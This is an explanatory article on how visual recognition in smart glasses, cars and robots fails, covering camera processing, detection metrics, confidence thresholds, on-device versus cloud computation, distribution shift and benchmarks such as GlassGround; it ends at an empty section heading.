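# Visual recognition in augmented reality and autonomous devices: how it fails and how it is tested

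## How devices turn camera images into decisions

Visual recognition is the automatic identification of objects, people, text and places in camera images. Smart glasses use it to answer a wearer's questions, augmented-reality headsets to attach virtual objects to real surfaces, cars to brake for pedestrians, drones and robots to avoid collisions, and fixed cameras to raise alarms or match faces. A neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, nearly always does the recognising. Developers train it by running it on example images, usually with known answers, and adjusting the numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. In use, the network produces an estimate, which other software or a person then acts on.

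Mistakes can happen at any point between the lens and the device's action, and they look much the same from outside. If a car fails to stop for someone, its camera may have faced into a low sun, its detector may have missed a clearly visible person, or its braking software may have discounted a correct detection. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how the device processes an image and acts on it.

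### From light to pixels

A lens focuses the scene onto a sensor, a grid of cells that each collect light for a set time, called the exposure. A long exposure gathers more light and gives a cleaner picture, but anything that moves smears. This smearing is large on a device that someone wears. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cameras on most commercial glasses have 12 to 16 megapixels, which means images roughly 4,000 pixels wide. Over a 100-degree view, that is about 40 pixels per degree. If the wearer's head turns at 100 degrees a second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears every still object across about 40 pixels. A shorter exposure keeps edges sharp but makes the picture darker and grainier.

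The raw readings then go through an image signal processor. Each cell normally records only one colour, so the processor fills in the other two (demosaicing). It also corrects the colours, compresses the range of brightness (tone mapping), removes noise and sharpens edges. Engineers designed these steps to make images look good to people. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, notes that these steps can accumulate errors and lose information that a recognition model needs. Smoothing the grain out of a night scene, for example, may also erase a distant person in dark clothes. *POS-ISP* (2026) offers some evidence from a set of real low-light photographs, where processing tuned for object detection generally gave better detection than the camera's own. Poor detection in the dark can therefore come partly from the processing before the detector.

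The device then compresses and resizes the image. The camera pipeline in *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) ends, like most, in JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. Many detectors then take an image only 640 pixels across. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 640 reduces a pedestrian 50 pixels tall to 8 pixels. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, the paper on a recent version of a widely used detector family, that under the usual training method, objects smaller than about 8 pixels could contribute nothing to what the model learned. Their version adds a correction for this, with a modest gain on small objects.

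### What goes into a model and what comes out

A classifier takes a whole image, or a crop from one, and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, but does not locate the object. Many classifiers scale the scores to add up to one, so an object outside the list still gets a label from it.

A detector draws a box around each object and names it. YOLO26 returns up to 300 detections per image by default. Each detection consists of six numbers: four for the box, one for the category and one for the confidence score, which is the number a model attaches to an answer. A segmentation model assigns pixels to categories or to individual objects. A robot can use the result to find the edge of a walkway, and a headset can use it to hide a virtual cup behind a real hand.

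A depth estimator takes one or more images and returns a distance for every pixel. If two cameras sit side by side with their lenses a distance *B* apart and a focal length of *f* pixels, a point that shifts by *d* pixels between the two images lies at distance *Z = fB/d*. With *f* = 1,000 pixels and *B* = 10 centimetres, a shift of 10 pixels means 10 metres and a shift of 2 pixels means 50 metres. At 50 metres, a half-pixel error in the shift changes the estimate to 40 or 67 metres. With a single camera there is no such shift to measure, so the model must rely on learned cues such as the usual size of a car.

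A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, which may include the location of an object. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes the common design, in which an image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of numerical tokens and a large language model processes these with the question to generate a reply. The device is therefore not limited to a fixed list of categories. However, the reply usually lacks a confidence score, which is a useful signal, and an answer invented from a blurred sign can be as fluent as one read from a sharp sign.

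### Successive frames, other sensors and the output

A single frame carries little information about motion and sometimes produces a false detection, so tracking software links detections over time. It predicts from recent movement where each box should appear next and treats a new box close to that prediction as the same object. The software can then keep track of an object through a frame or two in which the detector finds nothing. It can also wait until an object has appeared in several frames before accepting it. Waiting for three extra frames at 30 frames a second takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Yuan and colleagues note that matching is harder on glasses because the wearer's head moves quickly and hands block the view.

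Sensor fusion combines camera images with data from other sensors. A camera is good for identifying an object and its direction, radar measures distance and speed directly, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and motion sensors record how the camera moved. Designers can merge the raw measurements before recognition or merge the results from each sensor afterwards, but in both cases they must decide what the device does when the sensors' data conflict. If a car brakes only when both camera and radar detect an obstacle, it will make fewer false stops but miss more people than if it brakes when either one does.

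In the last step, the device uses the result to display a label on a lens, speak an answer, show an alert on an operator's screen or send a command to the brakes.

### Counting mistakes, and the price of a threshold

A true positive is a detection of something that is really there. A false positive is a detection of something that is not, and a false negative is a real object that the detector missed. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found:

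precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A detection counts as correct only if its box is in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the object's true box divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian fills a box 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This detection is correct under a minimum IoU of 0.5, but under a minimum of 0.75 it counts as both a false positive and a missed pedestrian. COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, averages results over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025). The resulting score is mean average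 precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall at many confidence thresholds into one number.

A device discards any answer that scores below its confidence threshold. Jocher and colleagues use 0.25 for some of their sample pictures, but no threshold is right for every purpose. An invented test has 1,000 short clips from a car's camera, 100 with a pedestrian in the car's path and 900 without. The car brakes whenever the pedestrian score reaches the threshold.

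| Threshold | Pedestrians detected | Pedestrians missed | Needless braking | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 60 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 15 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 2 | 97% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 detects six more pedestrians but causes 45 more needless stops, or 7.5 for each additional pedestrian. Most people would accept that. But real driving contains far more empty road than this test. With 90,000 empty clips instead of 900, and the same rate of false alarms, the same change would cause 750 needless stops for each additional pedestrian. At the 0.5 threshold, recall would still be 92%, but precision would fall below 6%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the object was in the test.

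If the score *p* were the true probability that a pedestrian is there, the best threshold for braking would depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *M* be the harm from missing a pedestrian and *F* the harm from a needless stop. Braking is better when *pM* is greater than *(1 − p)F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F/(F + M)*. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above 0.01. The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often it is right.

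Regulators look at both kinds of error. The 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has separate test procedures for pedestrians and for false activation. Nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now have some form of automatic braking under a voluntary commitment, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its stricter standard from 2029 to 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's administrator as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In July 2026, the agency closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard,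 according to Reuters in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### On the device or on a server

All of this takes computation, and small devices have little power for it. Typical smart glasses have a battery of 200 to 300 milliamp-hours, according to Yuan and colleagues, less than a twentieth of a phone's. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) puts the power of boards that run medium-sized and large vision models in real time at 5 to 25 watts. A 250 milliamp-hour battery holds about one watt-hour, so a 5-watt board would empty it in roughly twelve minutes while heating the side of the wearer's head. Designers therefore use smaller models, connect the device to a bigger computer, or combine the two.

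Smaller models are faster but less accurate. The smallest YOLO26 scores 40.9 mAP on COCO and takes 39 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, while the largest scores 57.5 and takes 526 milliseconds. On a server's graphics chip, the largest takes only 12 milliseconds. Microcontrollers are much more limited chips, with less than about a megabyte of fast working memory. The fastest detectors that Le and colleagues list for them take 0.1 to 1 second per image and score 7% to 17%. The most accurate take 1.3 to 12.8 seconds and score 35% to 41%. The microcontroller scores come from a more lenient test than COCO's, so the real accuracy gap with YOLO26 is probably wider than it appears.

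Published chip speeds can also mislead. In the same survey, the manufacturer's figures list 1 millisecond for a small YOLO model on a Hailo-8 accelerator, but the model takes 76 milliseconds on the same type of accelerator attached to a Raspberry Pi 5, a low-cost single-board computer. Le and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the host computer, which has to prepare images, clean up results and move data back and forth.

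A device can also send the image to the cloud. According to Meta's help page, its glasses do this when a wearer asks about their surroundings, then play back a spoken answer. Meta's researchers Shenoy, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) found in *Lumos* that a full-resolution photo could take several seconds to upload, against a few hundred milliseconds for a thumbnail of 450 by 600 pixels. But the thumbnail had too few pixels for the cloud model, which answered only 52% of questions about text correctly from it alone. Accuracy rose to 80% when the device read the text from the full-resolution photo and sent the words along with the thumbnail.

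Processing images on a nearby computer is a compromise between processing them on the device and in the cloud. *OpenGlass* (Li and Yao, 2026) describes an assistant for blind and low-vision users. A camera on the glasses sends a JPEG over Wi-Fi to a laptop, a compact VLM on the laptop writes an answer, and speech software reads it aloud. The median wait from the end of a question to the first sound was 1.0 seconds with the laptop, compared with 2.1 and 4.9 seconds with two cloud models, the slower of which was reached through a VPN. On 120 test questions, the cloud models' answers scored slightly higher, at 1.41 and 1.43 out of 2, compared with 1.33 for the laptop's. Both cloud models are now old, so the quality comparison is probably more outdated than the delay comparison.

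Designers can also split the model between devices. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026), the glasses encode the image and send the encoding to a phone, partly for privacy. A lighter encoder cut the delay on real glasses by 39% and the temperature rise by 22%, and the answers were about 86% as useful.

### Four places where a failure can start

Glare, blur, darkness, dirt on the lens or heavy compression can remove a pedestrian from the image before any model runs. Li and Yao report that blurred and dark frames from cheap cameras can also make a VLM more likely to invent content.

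The model can give a wrong answer even when the image contains the evidence for a correct one. In Li and Yao's test, the laptop model gave confident but false or unsafe answers to 9 of 24 questions about signs, but some of those frames were poor, so it is hard to tell whether the image or the model was at fault. One cause of wrong answers is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images in a model's training data and the images it processes in use. Changes in weather, lighting or camera can produce one without anyone intending it. Another cause is an adversarial input, which is an image, object or light pattern designed to make a model give a wrong answer. It can be as simple as a printed sticker, and a person looking at the same scene may notice nothing that would explain the error.

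A device can also misuse a correct answer, because its threshold is too high, its braking software applies the wrong rule, or the answer arrives late. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) argue in *From Seeing to Acting* that accurate components do not establish that smart glasses are useful, because evidence goes out of date and errors carry over into actions. Li and Yao found that the faster of their two cloud models took longer than 7.3 seconds to return one answer in twenty. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about ten metres in that time, so a correct warning about a step ahead would come well after they had passed it.

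Finally, the person relying on the device may misunderstand its output or trust it too much. Li and Yao describe their system as a visual-assistance platform and state that it is not a certified navigation aid. On all 30 questions about finding an object, the system gave a cautious reply, such as that the target was not confidently visible, and their scoring counts such replies as usable. The score does not measure whether a wearer misunderstands the reply, for example by hearing that the stairs are not visible and concluding that there are no stairs.

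## Why accuracy falls when images differ from the training data

Training adjusts a model to do well, on average, on its training images, but it does not control how the model behaves on other kinds of image. Developers usually test a new model on photographs held back from the same collection, and a high score there predicts accuracy on similar photographs. But people wear smart glasses in places where nobody collected training photographs, and the glasses' cameras may be newer than any of those photographs.

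Write *X* for an image and *Y* for its correct label. The training data come from a joint probability distribution, P_train(*X*, *Y*), which describes how often each pairing of image and label occurs. The images that a device meets in use come from another, P_use(*X*, *Y*), and a distribution shift is any difference between the two. Either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) P(*X* | *Y*)

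Here P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of each label given the image, and P(*X* | *Y*) is the distribution of images that share a label. The remedy depends on which factor has changed.

### What can change

A change in appearance alters the distribution of images, P(*X*), but not the probability of each label given an image, P(*Y* | *X*). Researchers call this covariate shift. For example, most of the training photographs for a pair of smart glasses may show daylight scenes, but the wearer may walk into a dim restaurant, where the image of a menu is dark and grainy but the correct label is still "menu". Fog or low sun can similarly change the images from a car's camera.

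A change in class frequency alters P(*Y*) but not how each class looks. Suppose half the training images for a warehouse camera contained a person, and the camera is now used in an aisle where only one image in 100 does. If an image is nine times as likely to occur with a person present as without, the correct confidence under the training frequencies is 90%. In the aisle, the odds are 9 × 1/99, so the correct confidence is about 8%. A model that still outputs 90% will raise many false alarms, even though it can distinguish people from pallets as well as before. If the developer knows the new frequency, they can correct the confidence with the same calculation, without retraining the model.

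The meaning of a label can also change, so that P(*Y* | *X*) differs for the same image. A camera on a building site may flag anyone without a hard hat as unsafe. If the site then also requires high-visibility vests, a picture of someone with a hat but no vest changes from safe to unsafe. Some of the old training labels are now wrong, so sharper images would not help.

Most data include several groups, whose proportions can change. Suppose a delivery robot's detector finds 95% of people on foot and 70% of people in wheelchairs. Where wheelchair users are 1% of passers-by, its overall recall is 94.75%. Outside a hospital where they are 20%, recall drops to 90%, although the detector handles each group exactly as before. The 94.75% figure also hides almost completely the detector's lower recall for wheelchair users.

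Finally, the device may encounter an object that fits none of its labels. A drone trained to recognise birds, trees and power lines may fly towards a kite. A classifier will give the kite one of those labels, while a detector may return nothing, in which case the drone treats the space as empty.

Moving a device to a new place can cause several of these changes at once. If a car is moved from a dry city to a snowy one, its cameras will record white roads, fewer cyclists, more people in heavy coats and, for the first time, snowploughs.

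Theory says little about how much accuracy a given shift will cost. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, start from a classical guarantee:

|accuracy in training conditions − accuracy in use| ≤ *d*

where *d* is a distance between the two distributions, such as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If 30% of a robot's images are of a kind absent from training and the rest match it, *d* is 0.3. An accuracy of 95% could then fall to 65%, or not fall at all. With no overlap *d* is 1, and the guarantee is empty. The size of the loss is therefore a matter for experiment.

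### Learning the background instead of the object

Much of the drop in accuracy on images unlike the training data comes from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the standard example. If cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass and camels on sand, a model can learn that an animal on grass is a cow.

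Training rewards a model for relying on the background when the background predicts the label better than the animal's shape does. In an invented example, 95% of the cows in a photo collection are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. A rule based on background alone is then 95% accurate, while a rule based on the animal's shape, which is often partly hidden, might be 90% accurate. On a dry farm where only a fifth of the cows stand on grass, the background rule finds 20% of them and the shape rule still finds 90%. The background rule would nevertheless have scored higher in a test on held-back photographs from the original collection.

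Models can learn shortcuts, such as relying on the background, even when the object alone would give perfect accuracy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple linear classifiers on easy tasks and found a geometric cause and a statistical one. The geometric cause is that the usual training method tends towards small weights. Because exceptions are few, sorting the typical examples by background and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting every example from the object. The statistical cause is that background is right for most examples, so the classifier comes to rely on it early in training, and undoing that reliance can take far longer than training normally lasts.

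Whether a cue is harmful depends on where the device will be used. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers typically call a correlation spurious when it doesn't hold at test time. Under a stricter view, which the paper illustrates with a photograph of a fish called a tench, only the fish's own pixels are relevant. The looser definition is probably more useful for a fixed camera. If a wildlife camera beside a waterhole records most of the zebras in a dataset, the waterhole is decent evidence of a zebra until someone moves the camera or installs the model on a different camera.

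Models can also use texture as a shortcut. A model that identifies a cat mainly by its fur may fail when blur or noise, such as from a different camera, removes the fur's fine pattern, even though a person can still see the cat's outline clearly.

### The same phone screen through a wearable camera

In most tests of distribution shift, the new images also show different objects or scenes, so it is hard to tell what lowered accuracy. Photographing a phone screen avoids this problem because a perfect digital copy of the screen's content already exists. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this in *GlassGround* to study what they call an observation shift, in which the scene and task stay the same and only the way the image is captured changes.

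The task is to find the button or menu item that an instruction refers to. An assistant in a headset has to do this before it can highlight the right place for someone learning an app. The researchers took 536 screenshots from 102 Android and iOS apps and prepared 3,250 tasks. They displayed each screenshot on the phone it came from and photographed it with four head-worn devices in four kinds of light. Each task has one screenshot and 16 camera images, for a total of 52,000 camera trials. The researchers chose the tasks from the screenshots so that nobody could leave out a target because it was hard to see in a photograph. The model answers with a point, which is correct if it lies inside the target's outline.

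Ten models with downloadable weights averaged 94.8% on the screenshots and 48.5% on the camera images. The drop might occur because the screen is small, slanted and surrounded by clutter, rather than because of how the camera captured it, so the researchers built two intermediate images. They made the first by shrinking the screenshot until the target was the same size as in the camera image. They made the second by warping the screenshot to match the phone's position and angle in the camera image and keeping the real surroundings. This second image differs from the camera image only in the screen's pixels, which come from the digital file instead of the camera.

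| Image given to the model | Ten open models (mean) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 94.8% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Resized screenshot | 85.4% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| Screenshot warped into the scene | 77.7% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Real camera image | 48.5% | 70.3% | 58.4% |

The open models fall from 94.8 to 48.5, a total loss of 46.3 points. Size accounts for 9.4 of these, and angle and background for another 7.7. The remaining 29.2 points, from 77.7 to 48.5, make up 63% of the loss.

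This split depends little on the order of the steps. When Wang and colleagues instead straightened the screen in the real photographs, using corners that people had checked, accuracy rose to 63.1%, still 31.7 points below the screenshots. That gap is 68% of the loss, so about two thirds of the fall comes from what the camera did to the screen's content. The researchers did not separate the effects of blur, noise, reflections and the camera's own processing, so it is unknown which of these lowered accuracy most.

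Two commercial models built for efficiency, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were tested on a subset of 500 tasks. The open models' average on the camera images was nearly the same on this subset as on the full set, so the columns are comparable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost less overall, but 24.7 of its 26.9 lost points, or 92%, came in the last step. For GPT-6 Luna the share was 82%. Both models handled a slanted screen in a cluttered scene well, and most of their loss came from the way the camera rendered the screen.

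The average also hides an enormous spread between devices:

| Device and image size in pixels | Dark room | Lamp-lit room | Outdoor shade | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria Gen 1 research glasses, 1,408 × 1,408 | 20.1% | 20.7% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Aria Gen 2 research glasses, 2,560 × 1,920 | 54.9% | 65.9% | 39.4% | 17.7% |
| Quest 3 headset, 3,840 × 2,160 | 79.1% | 82.5% | 77.4% | 47.0% |
| Galaxy XR headset, 2,560 × 2,560 | 64.0% | 79.4% | 74.9% | 38.4% |

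Direct sun was the worst condition on every device. Reflections covered parts of the screen, and some photographs had dark horizontal bands, probably because the exposure and the display's refresh were not synchronized. Resolution clearly matters, but it cannot explain all the differences in accuracy, since the Quest 3's accuracy fell 35 points between lamplight and sun at the same resolution. The effect of light also varied by device. The Galaxy XR did better in outdoor shade than in a dark room, where some of its images lost fine text, while the other three devices did better in the dark room.

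Models can score poorly even when the images contain enough information to identify the targets. In lamplight on the Aria Gen 1 glasses, the open models averaged about 21% on the shared subset, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 66% of the targets in the same images, so most of those images evidently contained enough information. In direct sun on the same glasses, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only 13.6%, so low accuracy there is much weaker evidence of a problem with the models.

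Everyday use would probably be harder than this test, because for the two Aria devices, annotators picked frames with clear screen content, and the team retook any photograph that cut off a target.

### Zooming, straightening and training on pairs

Wang and colleagues tried two fixes that don't change the model. In the first, the model guesses a location, the software crops the image to half its width and height around it, and the model tries again on the enlarged crop. This raised the open models' mean score from 48.5% to 59.4% on camera images and from 77.7% to 89.8% on the warped screenshots, so the gap between the two stayed at about 30 points. Zooming helps with small targets but does little about poor image quality. It also requires a second call to the model. One call took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on the team's headset prototype, including network time, so a person waiting for the next instruction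 would notice the added delay.

Automatically straightening the screen did slightly better, at 63.0%. But it lowered GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 58.4% to 46.7% and barely changed Claude Sonnet 5.5's, so developers cannot assume that straightening helps every model.

The third approach, PairDistill, changes the model through further training. It uses two copies of the same model. One copy stays fixed and processes the screenshot, while the other processes the matching camera image and learns from two penalties:

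loss = error in the predicted location + (1 − cos(*z*_camera, *z*_screenshot))

Each *z* is a list of numbers summarising how a copy of the model represents the target. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the second term trains the learning copy to represent a blurred button the way the fixed copy represents a sharp one. After training, the device needs only the camera image.

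The researchers trained on 4,636 pairs, all showing Android screens, from two of the four devices. On GlassGround's camera images, the model UI-Venus-2-9B improved from 55.1% to 64.5%, and MAI-UI-8B improved from 45.8% to 58.0%. Training on the camera images with only the location penalty brought them to 61.8% and 54.3%, so most of the gain came from having real camera images with correct answers. The models also improved on iPhone screens and on the two devices absent from training, where the gains were 8.7 and 13.9 points.

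With zooming added, the two models reached 69.6% and 64.4%, closing a little over a third of the gap between their original camera and screenshot scores. This is a substantial improvement from fewer than 5,000 photographs, but an assistant that highlights the wrong button nearly a third of the time is still a poor guide to an unfamiliar app.

### From synthetic damage to real cameras

GlassGround follows many earlier shift benchmarks, most of which test image classifiers. The older ones are mainly based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C (2019) applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's test images at five strengths each. ImageNetV2 (2019) contains new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure, and accuracy fell noticeably on them even though nobody intended a shift. For ObjectNet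 (2019), people photographed household objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles, which removed many of the shortcuts classifiers usually rely on. WILDS (2021) gathered ten datasets from real applications, including wildlife photographs from cameras absent from training and satellite images from later years. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that did very well on synthetic shifts still had large performance gaps under natural ones.

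ImageNet-C has since lost much of its value because models now train on billions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar distortions. Their replacement uses six distortions that are rare on the web. One builds the image from small tiles of other pictures, and another replaces its texture with bent vertical lines. Across nine web-trained models, scores on the new test had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks, so it separates models that had scored similarly before.

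Li and colleagues also ran 11,400 trials with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best participants, whereas people had clearly outperformed models on earlier tests of this kind. The newest systems tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are long out of date. Artificial distortion alone is no longer a reliable way to find images that people can recognise and models cannot. LAION-C also uses distortions, such as mosaics, that the cameras in smart glasses do not produce, so a good score on it may not carry over to images taken through a scratched lens.

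Other researchers used real cameras. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, 202,000 photographs of images on a monitor, taken with different exposure settings and with the lights on or off. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) added ImageNet-ES Diverse, 192,000 photographs of printed images under six kinds of lighting. They used both datasets to test Lens, a method that photographs the scene at several exposure settings and keeps the image on which the recognition model's confidence score is highest. Ordinary auto-exposure and the processing that follows it are designed for human viewers, not for the model. Baek and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 47.58%.

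In November 2026 a second team tested how far such results depend on the way the photographs were made. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of the source images, printed them at two sizes and photographed each size at two zoom levels. They ran the same 12 model configurations on their own photographs and on the released ones:

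| Photographs | Auto-exposure | Lens | Best exposure for each image and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Lens beat auto-exposure by 20.6 points on the released photographs but trailed it slightly on all four new sets. Just printing the images larger raised auto-exposure accuracy by more than 25 points, so much of what looked like sensitivity to light was apparently sensitivity to small, soft prints. The check used only twenty images, and its camera and lights differed from the original ones, so it does not prove that Lens never helps. The last column suggests that better exposure could still raise accuracy considerably. But high confidence did not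 reliably indicate a good exposure, and a developer who relied on the original benchmark would have expected a large gain that did not appear.

Artificial damage can still help direct expensive physical tests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, took images that 44 classifiers got right when clean and ranked them by how well the correct answer held up under 18 synthetic conditions. They then checked this ranking against real recaptures of the same images under fairly mild camera and lighting changes. The riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures when the camera photographed a screen and 45% when it photographed a print. Ranking the images by the model's confidence on the clean version found 58% and 36%. The synthetic test is therefore informative, but physically testing only the riskiest 20% would have missed more than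 half of the failures on prints.

The same paper points out that blur can lower the score for a correct label without changing the accuracy figure. This matters for any device with a confidence threshold. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a device with a threshold of 0.8 will discard a correct label that it would otherwise have accepted.

Benchmarks for vision-language models are newer and less settled. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a language model to choose realistic kinds of image damage for six areas of use, and found that robustness varied substantially between models. *OODBench* (2026) compared unfamiliar images with difficult ones. Patterns of accuracy loss were very similar across random sets of difficult images, with correlations above 0.9, but the pattern for unfamiliar images had a correlation of −0.65 with the pattern for difficult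 ones. If that holds generally, adding harder examples of the usual kind to a test will not show how a model handles unfamiliar images.

### Whether more training data solves the problem

The best argument for simply building better models on more data is that accuracy under shift often follows ordinary accuracy very closely. Miller and colleagues plotted one against the other for large numbers of models. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For 162 models on satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

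Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *a* Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + *b*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.3, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy gets 70.6% under shift, and a model with 95% gets 91.1%. The better model does better in both places, and its loss is smaller too, at 3.9 points against 9.4.

On smaller image sets, Miller and colleagues found that training on more images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it. A model above the line keeps more accuracy under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts, which researchers call effective robustness. Some papers measure it as the distance above the line, and others, including *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), divide shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy. The two measures can disagree, so a claim that one model is "more robust" than another should state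 which measure it uses. For the line described earlier, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 73% shifted accuracy is 2.4 points better than predicted, while one with 95% and 89% is 2.1 points worse but has the higher ratio, 0.94 against 0.91.

Improving a model's accuracy on ordinary tests does not always improve its accuracy on images that differ from the training data, because the linear relationship between the two has serious exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one in tissue images from a hospital absent from training, where models with 95% accuracy on ordinary tests scored anywhere from about 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, to 95%. Wildlife camera images were a milder exception. The linear fit had an R² of 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those that were not.

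GlassGround looks like another exception. Across its ten open models, the correlation between screenshot and camera accuracy is about −0.14, close to zero. Qwen3.8-27B came last on screenshots and first on camera images, while Muse Glimmer-30B came second on screenshots and last on camera images. These ten models all scored between 92% and 96% on screenshots, so the results don't rule out a linear relationship over a wider range. But they do show that a buyer choosing between good models cannot use screenshot scores to predict camera accuracy.

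Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually also do better under shift, but this relation can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that wrong training labels, combined with irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise them, caused this reversal on coloured digits and satellite images. In the digits experiment, stopping training before the model memorised the wrong labels restored the usual relation.

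Shortcuts should often produce such reversals, but benchmarks rarely show them. The benchmarks themselves may be the reason. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a test can expose reliance on a shortcut, and found that most leading datasets probably do not meet them. For example, if cows also stand on grass in the test photographs, a model that relies only on the grass will still identify them correctly.

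Average accuracy on a shifted test set can hide a drop on part of it. Suppose a model that is more accurate on ordinary images raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on half of the shifted set and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the other half. Overall accuracy still rises from 60% to 65%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets where higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. They found such subsets, some containing more than half of the test images. Because the method searches for these subsets, it will tend to find the worst ones, but the paper reports that the images in them had a common meaning and were not a random assortment.

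More varied training data might still help where more data alone does not. Training methods designed for unfamiliar conditions have a mixed record. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) re-ran such methods on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training did as well as any of them. Scores have risen a great deal since. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether the methods improved or the models they start from had simply trained on more of the web. The distinction matters less to a device maker, since a model that copes with fog because its training data contained fog is just as useful as one that generalises. The problem remains for conditions that are rare on the web, such as phone screens photographed through research glasses.

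An easier way to add variety is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of existing images. It helps when the alterations resemble the variation that occurs in use. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* found that adding variations in light and camera settings to existing augmentations improved robustness, even on older benchmarks. On the tissue images, strong augmentation reduced the differences between models but did not eliminate them. In GlassGround, randomly resizing the training photographs added between 0.4 and 1.3 points, while real camera images with correct answers had already added 5.4 and 7.6. The small gain from resizing is expected, because size was never the main difficulty there.

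On the whole, the evidence favours collecting data with the device's own camera, in the conditions where people will use it, over collecting more of the existing kind of data. But there is a limit to what even this data can fix. In direct sun on the Aria Gen 1, UI-Venus found 15.6% of the shared targets after its extra training, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 13.6%. When glare has erased a button from the photograph, training cannot recover it, and the most useful thing the glasses could do is detect that the image is too poor to use.

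## How a system can tell that it is not seeing properly

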